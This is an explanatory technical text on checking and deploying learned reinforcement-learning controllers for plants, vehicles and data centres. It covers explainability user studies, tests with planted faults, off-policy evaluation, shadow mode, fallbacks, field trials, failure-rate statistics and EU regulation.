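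After an incident, investigators have time to reconstruct the controller's decision, but they can do so only if it recorded the exact inputs, the version of the policy, any correction by a safety filter and any random numbers that affected the action. Bezold and colleagues' policy has an internal memory of earlier measurements, so the same readings can lead to different commands. To reproduce one of its decisions, investigators would also need the contents of that memory.

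Investigators also need to find the last state from which the vessel could still have been saved, and explain the command the controller gave there. When the controller heats at a deviation of 2.3, the damage follows at the twelfth step. The eleven commands in between are all full cooling, the best choice at that point, so an explanation of the last action would reveal no fault.

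## Whether explanations help people catch wrong actions

An explanation works as a safety check if people who see it stop more wrong actions than people who don't, without stopping many more correct ones. Researchers seldom measure this. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. Most of the earlier user studies they know of asked people to predict the next action, a different skill from noticing a wrong one.

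### Recognising a policy's goal

For their own study, Towers and colleagues trained four policies to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. The first earned points for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and ghosts, and the third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so it learned to lose lives quickly. They showed 100 people situations from the game, each with one of the four kinds of explanation from the last section, and asked which goal the policy had. Everyone answered four questions for each kind of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

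| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers given confidently | Correct among confident answers | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

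The two explanations of future outcomes did best, probably because a goal becomes clear only over many steps. A single action often fits several goals. For example, a move to the left may lead towards a dot or away from a ghost. However, the forecast's advantage came mostly from one goal. Only the policy that lost lives had negative forecast rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign, and about half of their answers for it were correct. For the other three goals, accuracy was about 30%, not far above guessing.

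When people used saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the image people think matter for a goal differ from those the network relies on. For example, a highlighted ghost might look like evidence that the policy avoids ghosts when it is steering into them. This fits Atrey and colleagues' 2019 warning about such maps. If many people make the same mistake, asking a second person to check the map may not help.

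With the saliency explanation, people gave almost half of their answers confidently, but fewer than a quarter of those confident answers were correct. They felt they understood the one-sentence description almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with it was 24 percentage points lower. Confidence was a useful guide only with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. An engineer therefore cannot choose an explanation by asking operators whether they find it clear.

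The policy that tried to lose lives is the closest of the four to a faulty controller. Even with the video, only 45 of 100 answers identified it, while 49 attributed its behaviour to hunting ghosts or staying alive. The study had no group without explanations, so it ranks the four methods but does not show whether any of them is better than giving no explanation.

### Following a decision tree

Qian and colleagues tested whether 50 people could use a decision tree that copies a Ms. Pac-Man policy. In the comprehension task, participants were given the tree and the measurements for four game states, and had to say which action the tree would choose. This measures whether people can follow the tree's rules. In the trust task, they rated their trust in the tree's decisions from 1 to 5. The paper describes this task in one place as a comparison of game clips from the tree and the original policy,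 and in another as a single rating after the four questions.

Neither task measures whether people notice a bad action. Someone can follow every branch correctly and not notice that the resulting action kills Ms. Pac-Man. This is especially likely here because the measurements are numbers that a network extracted from the image, and they have no meaning for a person. In one question, for instance, feature 2 is 6909.615. The questions list only features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree starts by testing feature 13, which suggests that the study used a different version of the tree. Qian and colleagues chart the answers but do not state an overall accuracy.

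### Finding the cause of a fault

The best results come from people who already know something went wrong. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios. The researchers had changed one thing in each, for example by moving or blocking an object. Participants had to choose which object was affected and what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly.

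Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. A randomly chosen group of 37 also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated image of what the robot would have had to observe to take the correct action. These were the results:

| Change in the kitchen | Correct without the images | Correct with the images |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 33% | 86% |
| Essential object removed | 42% | 84% |
| Essential object blocked | 27% | 62% |
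| Non-essential object removed | 3% | 27% |
| All scenarios | 26.5% | 64.9% |

Both groups took about three and a half minutes per scenario, so the improvement did not require extra time. But the task was easier than catching a fault, because participants knew that the robot had failed and one of the snapshots showed the moment it went off course. The program also needs the correct action to generate the image. An accident investigator usually has all of this information, but an operator deciding whether to allow an action does not. The policies were also unusually brittle because the researchers deliberately trained each one in a kitchen that never changed.

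Explanations may also help engineers find a cue that triggers wrong actions before a controller enters service. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) planted such a cue in a simulated car's controller. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and in a certain position relative to another car, then began trying to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students knew about the collisions and had to find the trigger. Eight could search recorded clips by lane and position, while the other five received a fixed selection of important moments.

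Four of the eight students with the search tool named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five with fixed clips. Four of those five had suggested the right trigger at first, but three then dropped it for a broader answer that was only partly right. Several complained that they could not find clips to test their ideas. Thirteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and each session took about 45 minutes, but the result fits the advice to treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. Recorded clips also show what the policy did, although they cannot show a trigger that never occurred in them.

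### Drivers and plant operators

People have much less time when the controller is already running. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator and gave each six silent failures, in which the car headed for a hazard without warning. One group had no display. The other groups saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, its planned path, or both. A driver could therefore notice that a pedestrian had no box, or that the planned path ran into a pedestrian. The researchers had driven and recorded the routes themselves, so the study tests the displays and not a learned policy.

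Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the analysis. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over, while darkness and hidden hazards made a large difference. With only 12 drivers per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Wang and colleagues found an indirect effect. The displays raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness, and higher ratings went with more successful takeovers. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, knowing how it had ended, so a successful takeover may have raised the rating.

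Showing the planned path also raised trust by about 16 points compared with no display, and the combined display raised it by 21, on a scale where ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Trust rose even though the car had failed in every event the drivers were rating. The combined display led to lower awareness than the boxes alone, so more information was not always better. On average, drivers took over about a second before the collision would have happened, which is too little time to study a decision tree.

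An operator in a chemical plant may have minutes to respond instead of seconds. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) tested 47 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. About half of them had a panel that showed the likely cause of a problem and a control setting calculated by reinforcement learning. They reacted faster and had a lower workload than the others, but they also had lower situation awareness. The plant recovered about equally well in both groups. Eye tracking showed that people with the panel concentrated more on its suggestions than on the written procedures.

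The researchers treated the suggestions as optimal, so they did not measure whether anyone would have noticed a wrong one. The shift in attention is still a concern because an operator who looks less at the plant has less information for questioning the advice. As an automatic safeguard, the system displayed the exact setting only if the value fell within a range calculated by a separate probabilistic model.

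### When the explanation itself is wrong

Explanations can be least accurate when people most need them. *xSRL* (2024) summarises a policy as a graph of typical states and actions, with estimates of reward and risk. For a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles, the graph correctly predicted the robot's action in 63.4% of steps during normal operation, but in only 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the actions.

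In the user studies, 270 people answered questions about what the robot would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. Those who saw the full explanation answered 77.4% of the questions correctly when a safety mechanism protected the robot, but 60.4% when it was under attack without protection. Those who saw a graph without the reward and risk estimates scored 73.7% and 60.4%, so the estimates made no difference to accuracy for the unprotected robot. These studies also lacked a group that saw no explanation.

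*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) found that errors in an automated car's explanations reduced people's comfort, confidence and willingness to rely on the car, especially when the error could cause serious harm. Relying less on the car is useful if the error reflects a real fault in the driving. But if only the explanation is wrong, a passenger who notices the error might take over from a car that is driving correctly.

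Errors that look plausible are more dangerous. For example, the vessel model that overestimates cooling falsely forecasts a recovery, which gives an operator more reason to approve the action than the temperature alone would. A clearer display would make this worse, because the forecast comes from the same faulty model that chose the action.

The case for explanations is therefore strongest after an incident, when investigators know that something failed and have time to test possible causes. Explanations are also promising before deployment if engineers check each suspected fault in a simulator or in recordings. There is little evidence that they help people approve individual actions in real time. An automatic safety filter is the better choice for fast decisions. Buyers should test whether explanations help with slower ones, such as those about a grid controller's recommendations, before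 relying on them.

### A test with planted faults

A buyer can run such a test in a simulator, with the people who will supervise the controller:

1. Engineers prepare several faulty versions of the policy, with faults that its training method could plausibly cause. For a cloned policy, this might be a wrong cue, and for a planner, a model that overestimates the effect of braking or cooling. The explanations must come from the faulty version itself, because a hand-made one might reveal the fault too clearly.
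2. They mix the wrong actions with a larger number of correct ones, including some that are unusual but right. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) planted a silent failure in every automated drive. That suits a study of how drivers respond to failures, but a test of detection also needs drives without faults, or people can succeed by always intervening.
3. They assign operators at random to work with or without explanations. Both groups see the same measurements and have the same time to decide as they would in service.
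4. A third group receives explanations taken from other, unrelated situations. If these operators approve actions as readily as those with genuine explanations, the explanations may be reassuring people without informing them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly asked participants to identify explanations that contained made-up content.
5. For every action, the program records whether the operator allowed or stopped it, how long the decision took and how confident the operator was.

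The two main results are

detection rate = (wrong actions stopped) / (all wrong actions shown)

false-alarm rate = (correct actions stopped) / (all correct actions shown)

A higher detection rate alone can be misleading. Suppose operators stop 60% of wrong actions and 10% of correct ones without explanations, and 75% and 25% with them. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well people tell wrong actions from correct ones:

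d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Here d′ is 1.53 without explanations and 1.35 with them. The explanations have made the operators more suspicious, but slightly worse at telling the two apart.

The harm from false alarms also depends on how rare faults are in service. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are wrong, the operators in this example would catch 7 or 8 of them with explanations instead of 6, but they would also stop about 2,500 correct actions instead of 1,000. Many operators would soon start to ignore their own doubts, or the plant would stop using the controller.

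To reliably detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of wrong actions caught, each group in the test has to judge about 80 wrong actions, if the judgements are independent. Eight operators judging ten faults each would be enough, but one person's answers tend to be similar, so 15 to 20 operators per group would be safer. The buyer should also report each type of fault separately, because an explanation might reveal a wrong cue almost every time and still make people more likely to approve an action based on a faulty model.

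## Testing a controller and putting it into service

Even after training a policy carefully, adding a safety filter and studying its explanations, an engineer may not know how it will behave on the real machine. Engineers usually find out by giving it authority in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tests on held-out data, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin (a simulator that follows the real plant's measurements), operation beside the existing controller, a limited trial and full use. Full use should begin only after the engineers have tested the monitoring and the switch back to the old controller.

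| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Faulty sensors, forbidden commands, predictions that ignore the action | Results of actions that nobody tried | Impossible critic estimates, or few logged actions like the policy's |
| Simulation | Failures in long runs, extreme weather or equipment faults | Effects that the simulator omits | Any serious violation, or much worse results in a second simulator |
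| Beside the existing controller, without authority | Missing inputs, late commands, disagreements | States that the policy's own actions would cause | Forbidden commands, or disagreements that nobody can explain |
| Limited authority with a fallback | Real effects of the policy's actions | Rare events, other seasons, effects of wider authority | A broken limit, frequent use of the fallback, or no benefit |
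| Full operation with monitoring | Wear, drift and some rare events | Events that have not happened yet | Growing prediction errors, or a new kind of near miss |

### Estimating performance from old data

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's return from runs under a different controller. The basic method gives more weight to logged runs whose actions the new policy would probably have chosen:

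estimate = the average over all logged runs of (weight × return)

weight = the product over all steps of π(u | x) / μ(u | x)

Here π(u | x) is the probability that the new policy takes the logged action, and μ(u | x) is the probability that the old controller took it.

Suppose the operators chose between two commands at each step by tossing a coin, while the new policy always makes the same choice in a given state. Each matching step doubles a run's weight, and one different step reduces it to zero. After 20 steps, only about one run in a million still matches. The method is correct on average over many logs, but its estimate from a single log of 10,000 runs is useless. The log will probably contain no matching run, which makes the estimate zero. If it contains one, the estimate is about 105 times that run's return.

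The problem is worse when a plant follows fixed control rules, because its log contains only one command for each state. Weighting the logged data cannot show what a different command would do, so the engineer has to extrapolate with a critic or a learned model. If the policy was trained on the same log, the errors that led it to choose a bad action can also raise its score. Holding back part of the log for testing does not help, because that part lacks the same actions.

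Accurate predictions do not guarantee good control. In the chess experiment, policies with almost the same action error had very different success rates. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves. Recorded data are therefore more useful for rejecting a policy than for approving one.

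### From the simulator to the plant

Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, compare simulated and real results for the heating network of a research factory. It has two engines that produce heat and electricity, a boiler and heat storage. Engineers fitted the simulator to the plant's data, and over two days its energy totals were within 6% of the measurements for electricity and 5% for gas. The policy trained in it looked better than the existing rules until it ran on the plant:

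| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned policy, simulated | Rules, real | Learned policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below the target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The policy cut costs by 18% in simulation, but on the real plant it cost 4% more than the rules. The real tests covered only three days and began from different conditions, so the 4% difference may mean little. Still, the expected saving did not appear, and the water was clearly too cool. An early warning was that several of the simulator's fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges. Lademann and colleagues take this as evidence of an error in the model or the measurements.

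Replaying several past runs is more informative than replaying one. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) tests a policy for a fusion device in simulations rebuilt from four earlier experiments. The policy followed the commanded position in all four without retuning, but its peak deviation was 6 mm in one and 37 mm in another.

DCVerse, a platform for data-centre cooling, uses a digital twin during operation as well. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe the procedure:

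1. The program updates the twin with the latest measurements.
2. Several trained policies each propose an action.
3. The twin predicts the result of each proposal, and the program moves unsafe proposals to the nearest safe action.
4. The program picks the best one. An expert can approve it, change it or choose a cautious backup policy instead.

The best policy used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and kept temperature and humidity within their limits throughout. Zhang, Yan and colleagues measured this saving in the twin, not in the live data centre. The twin's average error in total cooling power was 1.86%, almost half the saving. Some of that error should cancel out when both controllers run in the same twin. But the policy chose colder water and less airflow than the rules did, so the result depends on the twin being accurate at settings the plant may rarely have used.

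Model exploitation is also a risk, because the same twin is used to train the policies, select the best one and check its actions. A second simulator would provide a more independent test.

### Running without authority

In *shadow mode*, the existing controller runs the machine while the new policy receives live measurements and a program records the actions the policy would have taken. This reveals practical faults such as a missing sensor value, a command in the wrong unit or a decision that takes too long. Engineers can also review the moments when the two controllers' actions differ most.

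In shadow mode, the policy's commands don't affect the system, so the test can't show whether its errors would compound. The vessel's clone from the section on demonstrations would pass easily, because its commands stay very close to the expert's while the expert is in control. Even after passing for a year, it would destroy the vessel soon after taking over. Comparing the predicted effects of the clone's and the expert's commands would reveal the fault, since only the expert's make the deviation shrink.

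A further step is to show the policy's proposals to operators, who decide whether to follow them. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early industrial example, a system introduced at four coal-fired power stations in China. Its policy learned from one to two years of logs and recommended settings for the coal mills, fans and air valves. In six tests at two of the stations, each lasting one to about two hours, the largest gains in combustion efficiency were 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. A gain of 0.5% in a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

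These were before-and-after tests, so a change in the coal or the equipment during the hour could have contributed to the gain. The tests also provide no evidence about the policy running alone, because operators made every change. The display marked an operator's setting in red or yellow when it differed from the policy's. That encourages operators to treat the difference as their own mistake, so they should first take a test with planted faults, as described in the previous section.

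### Limited authority and a fallback

In 2024, the operator of a commercial data centre in China let a policy trained on the centre's operating logs control air-cooling units in a server room. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy at first controlled only four of the room's 11 units, then six after good results, and later all of them. It ran for more than 2,000 hours in total without breaking a temperature limit. The cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy for each kilowatt-hour used by the servers.

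That measure counts only the electricity used by the air-cooling units. The policy slowed their fans and opened the cold-water valves slightly further, which may have shifted some work to the chillers outside the room. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues also compared different dates with similar server loads, sometimes autumn days with days in May. The saving for the whole cooling plant could therefore be smaller.

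Starting with four units limits the harm from a bad command because the other seven can compensate. That compensation can also hide a fault that appears only when the policy controls all the units. A physical test bench helps expose such faults. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues built a small room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where breaking a limit would not disturb any customers. Conservative Q-learning and an older method used little energy there but let the air get too warm.

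A *fallback* is a trusted controller that takes over when the new one fails. It has to act while the machine is still in its recoverable set. Suppose the vessel's fallback applies full cooling as soon as the deviation exceeds a trigger T, and the new policy fails by heating at full power. From a reading just below T, the next deviation is 1.2T + 0.5. This must not exceed 2.5, so T can be at most 1.67. If the handover takes one more step, the requirement becomes

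1.2 × (1.2T + 0.5) + 0.5 ≤ 2.5, or T ≤ 0.97

Engineers should therefore measure how long a handover takes and test it with deliberately bad commands before the trial begins.

### The trials on two chiller plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of such a trial. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested a learned controller on two chilled-water plants. One served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team had no accurate simulator, so the controller learned from plant data alone.

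Every five minutes, it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use:

1. The program read 50 measurements and generated about 100,000 combinations of settings. All of them respected 59 fixed rules about which settings were allowed.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value of each measurement that had to stay within a limit. There were 24 such limits.
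3. For an upper limit, the program kept only combinations with

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest sum of predicted energy and standard deviation. In 5% of decisions, it instead favoured promising combinations on which the networks disagreed, in order to learn more about them.

A month of operation produced about 10,000 examples, and the team retrained the networks every day. The team wrote rules by hand for the number of running chillers, because a chiller should not start or stop more than once every two hours and the networks covered only the next 15 minutes.

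Trane's existing controller followed fixed rules, and many settings hardly changed in its log. The first networks, trained on this data, learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's load while ignoring the settings. Their prediction error was low, but their predictions could not be used to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

To detect this, the team wrote a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a cooling load of about 700 kW, but less at 2,800 kW. Each test took a recorded state, changed one setting and compared the predicted effect with the expected one. The team decided whether to install a new version mainly by its average error on these tests. Reducing the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 improved the test results but sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The networks still did not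 learn how the condenser pumps affect energy use. The team then trained them only on data from the new controller's own operation, although the old log was about ten times larger.

*The limits also caused problems.* Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted and left no permitted combination of settings, and others banned settings that the old controller used routinely. The team and Trane corrected both kinds by hand. Other limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Overall, the new controller kept the measured quantities within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old one, so its reported success in respecting the limits means only that it roughly matched the old controller.

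At one point, the chillers' faulty thermometers read 2°F higher than the main one, so the controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F to get water at the permitted maximum of 45°F. This saved energy, but if a technician had recalibrated the thermometers, the same setting could have made the water too warm until the networks adapted.

The old controller remained the default. The learned one could act only after an operator flipped a switch. The plant returned to the old controller automatically if a limit was exceeded by more than the tolerated amount or if the program found no permitted action. Either company could also switch off the learned controller.

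The team measured the savings by running the two controllers on alternate days for three months at each plant. They discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than Trane's at one plant and 13% less at the other. Trane's controller was a strong baseline because engineers had tuned it before the trial.

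The savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads, so the figure for a whole year could differ. The networks and the software also changed during the trial, so the result is evidence for a controller that engineers maintain closely, not for a fixed policy.

### How many trials are enough

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

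(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes 20 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 13.9%, so it could still fail about once in seven attempts. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes almost 3,000. For large n, the bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473.

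The same rule works for hours of operation. The data centre ran for 2,000 hours without a violation, but that trial was too short to rule out a rate of 3/2,000 per hour, or about one violation every four weeks. This does not mean that violations are likely.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble future use. Three hundred grasps of the same cup on the same morning provide little evidence about grasping other cups. Retraining creates a new policy, so strictly speaking the count starts again. The chiller controller changed every day, so no single version could have collected 300 days of evidence. In such cases, the evidence applies to the whole procedure, including the checks before each update and the fallback.

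Savings need enough data as well. Suppose a plant's daily energy use still varies by 10% after the engineer corrects for weather and load. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 5%, the trial needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)² ≈ 63 days

under each controller, or about four months in total. A saving of 9% needs only about 20 days each.

### Full operation and rare events

There is good public evidence of full industrial operation for only a few learned controllers. Outside robotics, games and language models, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds few field uses of reinforcement learning, only some of them adequately documented. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that real-world use in power systems is mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management, while work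 on grids relies mostly on simulation. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's well-known early report of a 40% cut in cooling energy drew criticism because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it. A later, better-documented Google trial using model predictive control cut costs by 17.9%.

A machine keeps changing after its controller goes into full operation. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose efficiency over months as dirt and minerals build up, then recover immediately after cleaning. Engineers can watch for such changes by tracking prediction errors and how often the safety filter or fallback intervenes. After a major repair or retraining, the policy should repeat at least a short version of the earlier stages.

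Monitoring can also reveal dangers that trials were too short to include. The robotaxi company Waymo has one of the largest records of any automated machine. Over 271 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to company figures quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

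The comparison includes enough crashes that chance cannot explain a difference of this size. Rarer kinds of crash take more miles to assess. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. That is more than Waymo's total distance in this comparison.

Other failures do not appear in injury-crash statistics. Suppose several driverless cars enter a road closed for construction, and nobody is hurt. The mistake would not be counted, although it could have killed a worker. This example also shows why a fleet's miles are not independent trials. When many cars run the same software, one unfamiliar situation can cause several of them to make the same mistake.

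An operator can prepare for such incidents by deciding in advance which areas, speeds or machines to take away from the controller after each type. Waymo's crash figures do not show how much any one training method contributed to the results, because they measure the whole vehicle and how the company operates it.

### What standards and laws require

Some rules require parts of this evidence. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 9 requires developers to test such systems before use, against metrics and probability thresholds they set beforehand. Other articles require automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring in service. These duties were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing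 them, so developers have to check which date applies. A control policy that only saves energy, with a separate system responsible for safety, may not count as high-risk.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which covers industrial robots, applies from January 20, 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Machines with such behaviour must record data on their safety-related decisions and stay within their defined task and movement space. For road vehicles, California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. These permits roughly follow the stages above.

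IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets limits on failure rates that are too low to demonstrate realistically through trials of a learned policy. For a safety function that works continuously, even the standard's lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this through operation alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years on one machine. It is more practical to give the safety function to a separate, simpler device, such as a temperature cut-off, and to design the plant so that it stays safe when the learned policy fails.
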